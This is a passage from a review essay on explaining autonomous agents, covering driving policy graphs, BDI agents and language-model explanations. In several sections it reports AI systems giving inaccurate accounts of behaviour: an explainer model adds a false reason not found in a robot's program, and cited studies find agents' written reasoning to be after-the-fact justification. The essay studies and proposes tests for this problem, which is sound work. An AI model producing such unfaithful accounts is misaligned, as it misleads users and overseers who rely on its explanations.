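In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) built a graph from 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. They proposed safe desires, such as keeping in lane or stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. Using the graph, they attributed at least one intention to the car 75.7 per cent of the time, with a reliability of 92.0 per cent. Much of this was ordinary lane keeping. The intention to let a pedestrian cross appeared only 1.0 per cent of the time, and the car fulfilled it in 83.6 per cent of cases.

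In one scene, another car cut in without signalling and the recorded car braked. The method's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20 per cent chance of raising that intention by 0.008. This is unconvincing, and Montese and colleagues suggest that the car was avoiding an obstacle, a desire missing from their list. The method can only choose among the purposes it has been given, though the number at least shows how poor the best available explanation was. In the same scene, the car's first lane change appeared late in the graph because a lane divider was missing from the digital map, which made the description of the car's position wrong.

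The names of the desires can also mislead, as they did in the virtual job applicant's goal tree. A car fulfils "ignore stop sign" if it is moving near a stop sign and does anything except brake or stop. The recordings have two frames per second, so a driver who coasts for half a second and then stops properly would fulfil the unsafe desire first and the safe one afterwards. Such overlaps seem to be common, judging by the published totals. The graph attributed a safe intention 75.4 per cent of the time, an unsafe one 6.2 per cent, and either kind 75.7 per cent. It must therefore have attributed both kinds at once about 5.9 per cent of the time, which is nearly every time it attributed an unsafe one.

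### Language models that put a log into words

A language model can replace the sentence templates and dictionaries that turn a log into English. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model a BDI agent's current mental state and uses it to answer users' questions about the agent's behaviour. Another system does the same for robots controlled by a behaviour tree, a chart of checks and actions that the robot works through in order.

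A model that turns a robot's log into an explanation can add a false reason. For example, if the log records that the dishwasher was closed and the robot went to open it, the model could write that the robot did this first to save time. That reason sounds sensible but appears nowhere in the program. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations* points out that the model's explanation is not guaranteed to match the behaviour tree's reasoning. In a user study of the behaviour-tree system, people also found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones made from templates.

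Fluent models can also fail to be brief. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), a model shortened explanations of how two robot plans differed. It usually produced a single clear paragraph, but one explanation was 941 words long and listed almost every difference.

One remedy is to check each claim before the model writes the final text. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that are language models using tools such as web search. The method first splits the agent's task into requirements. At each step, a language model proposes what the agent treated as settled and what evidence it had, and must cite the log entry that supports each claim. Ordinary code then discards claims whose citations don't fit, and the language model writes its explanation only from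 the claims that remain. If the agent acted as though a requirement was met but the log contains no evidence for it, the method labels that requirement "ungrounded".

For comparison, human annotators filled in the same kind of report by hand for a sample of 32 logs. For an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, the checked reports agreed with 90 per cent of the annotators' entries, against 7.5 per cent when the same model filled in the form without the checks. The scoring was strict, since one wrong detail made the whole entry an error. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is lightweight, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. The checked reports did worst, at 64 per cent agreement, on logs that mainly recorded the agent's reasoning rather than its tool use.

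These checks catch claims that the log doesn't support. They don't establish why the agent acted, because Vineis and colleagues infer what the agent treated as settled from what it did next, much as researchers infer an intention from a policy graph. For a BDI program, a designer could make the check stricter by having code reject any sentence that cites a belief outside the conditions of the selected plan.

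Without a log, a language model can only interpret an agent's behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) approximates an agent's choices with a set of decision rules, then has a language model explain the rules that applied. In a search-and-rescue example, one agent's rules check only for unexplored rooms. The paper infers that this agent is interested in exploration because it is "choosing to ignore visible rubble". The rules support only the claim that rubble made no difference to what the agent did. An agent that weighed the rubble and decided against clearing it would behave the same way as one that had never learned to notice it.

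### Language models inside a BDI agent

Designers can also keep the BDI structure and use a language model for part of it. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey systems that use machine learning for beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They want designers to keep these components because they see a trend towards what Ricci and colleagues call eliminativism, the view that a capable enough model makes such concepts unnecessary. Their survey also includes programs that nobody designed as BDI agents, for example by counting a model's notes about the world as its beliefs. This is reasonable for a survey, but it is another case of reading beliefs into a system.

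In such a hybrid, each use of the model can put a different gap into the explanation:

| What the model does | What the trace shows | What may be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a camera image into a belief | The robot believed the door was closed | What in the image led to the belief |
| Judges whether a plan's condition holds | The condition "the weather is dry enough" held | Which beliefs the judgement used, if any |
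| Writes a new plan | The robot adopted the plan, with its stated purpose | Whether the purpose had anything to do with the steps |

The first gap is familiar, since the why-button also stops at perception. The second is more serious, because besides the stored beliefs, a language model draws on what it absorbed in training, which no belief entry records. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, explain that telling a language model a fact does not revise what it has learned. If a prompt states that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the statement in that conversation, but its weights stay the same.

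A program might therefore store the belief that the forecast is for rain, ask a model whether it is dry enough to hang out the washing, and get an answer based on the usual weather in July. The trace would list the forecast among the agent's beliefs, and a reader would assume that it had affected the answer. Debrief's method also works here, by changing the forecast, rerunning the judgement and checking whether the answer changes.

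Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, define a formal vocabulary for answering questions such as which beliefs motivated a desire and when an intention was formed. In one experiment, they gave this vocabulary to language models to see whether it helped the models spot contradictions and produce coherent descriptions of mental states. In another, they connected it to a running reasoning platform and used it to describe the program's own beliefs and intentions. The two uses can produce identical sentences, but only the second produces sentences that describe entries the program uses.

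### Language models that state their own goals

When a language model is the agent, it often writes out a goal, a plan and a reason before each action. This text is easy to read and resembles the record of a BDI agent, but it is not a log of the decision, because the model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text. The reasons may have shaped the action, or they may be plausible explanations for a choice the model would have made anyway.

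*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites studies in which agents' plans and their reasons for using a tool did not determine the outcome. It adds that agents store their reasoning in memory, so an unsupported reason can become a premise for later decisions. A user who traced a later action back to that reason would have no sign that it was unsupported.

The most direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) did this with an agent answering a question about global warming, forcing it to start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change. The agent's final answer was nearly identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97. On general-knowledge questions, answers tended to stay closer to the original when the reasoning was longer.

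*Project Ariadne* concludes that the agent's reasoning is a justification added afterwards. In this case, the first line of reasoning clearly did not settle the answer. But the premise was false, and the model had presumably learned the opposite from a great deal of text. Like the firefighter who had both an order and his own idea, it had more than one sufficient reason. The paper itself suggests that longer reasoning may give the model more chances to correct its course. If the later steps brought it back to the right answer, those steps did affect the answer. A fairer test would use a premise the model has no prior view about, such as the price of a particular train ticket, and check whether its choice of train follows the price.

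*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not cause its output, but it reports evidence from studies of models' internal workings that written reasoning can be an active cause in sufficiently large models. One tool it lists is activation patching, in which researchers replace some of the internal values in one run with values from another and see how the output changes.

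These results are compatible because an agent's written reasoning can affect what it does in one task but not in another, and a reader can't tell which from the text. A stated goal is therefore a hypothesis about the agent that needs testing in the kind of task where people will rely on it.

### Whether an ascribed goal has to be in the machine

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous. They cite warnings about self-deception and harm, and someone who has watched a few games may mistake luck for purpose. But they argue that, since people explain behaviour by intentions all the time, it is better to check the attributions over many observations and publish how often they hold. On this view, "it intends to deliver the soup" is a good explanation if it lets the listener predict a delivery.

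Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict what an agent will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) shows participants a question and a language model's answer, then has them guess the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. Participants are told to guess the model's answer even if they think it is wrong. If the guesses don't improve, the explanation has no predictive value, however convincing it sounds. The same design would suit policy graphs. Viewers could watch a driving scene, stop before the car reacts, and predict its next move with and without the attributed intention. Montese and colleagues plan to study whether their explanations affect trust, which would not show whether they improve prediction.

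The opposing position is that ascribed goals mislead unless they correspond to something that produces the behaviour. A false explanation can predict behaviour well as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a car always slows down at crosswalks with pedestrians on them. "It wants to let people cross" predicts this, and so does "it slows down at painted stripes". The explanations predict different behaviour when a pedestrian steps into the road where there are no stripes. If the car is responding only to the stripes, someone who accepted the first explanation might step out in front of it, expecting it to slow down.

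Researchers can test this position by intervening, as Debrief does in its reruns. They can change the supposed reason from outside, by removing the stripes in a simulator, or from inside, by patching a model's internal values. Recorded behaviour can't replace these interventions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that explaining why an agent did not do something else would need a causal model, which a policy graph doesn't contain.

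Much of the disagreement disappears if the prediction test includes unfamiliar situations. An explanation that still predicts correctly after the stripes are gone has also passed an intervention test. The remaining disagreement comes from people wanting to use the explanation for different purposes. A teammate in Overcooked only needs to predict whether the other agent is about to deliver the soup, whatever produces the behaviour.

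Montese and colleagues intend a more demanding use, helping to judge whether a car drives legally and who is accountable after an accident. An entry such as "ignore stop sign" is not enough for this, because the graph would record it both when the car's software detected the sign but failed to respond, which is a decision-making fault, and when it never detected the sign, which is a perception fault. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to examine the software or show the car the same junction again with a sign it could not miss.
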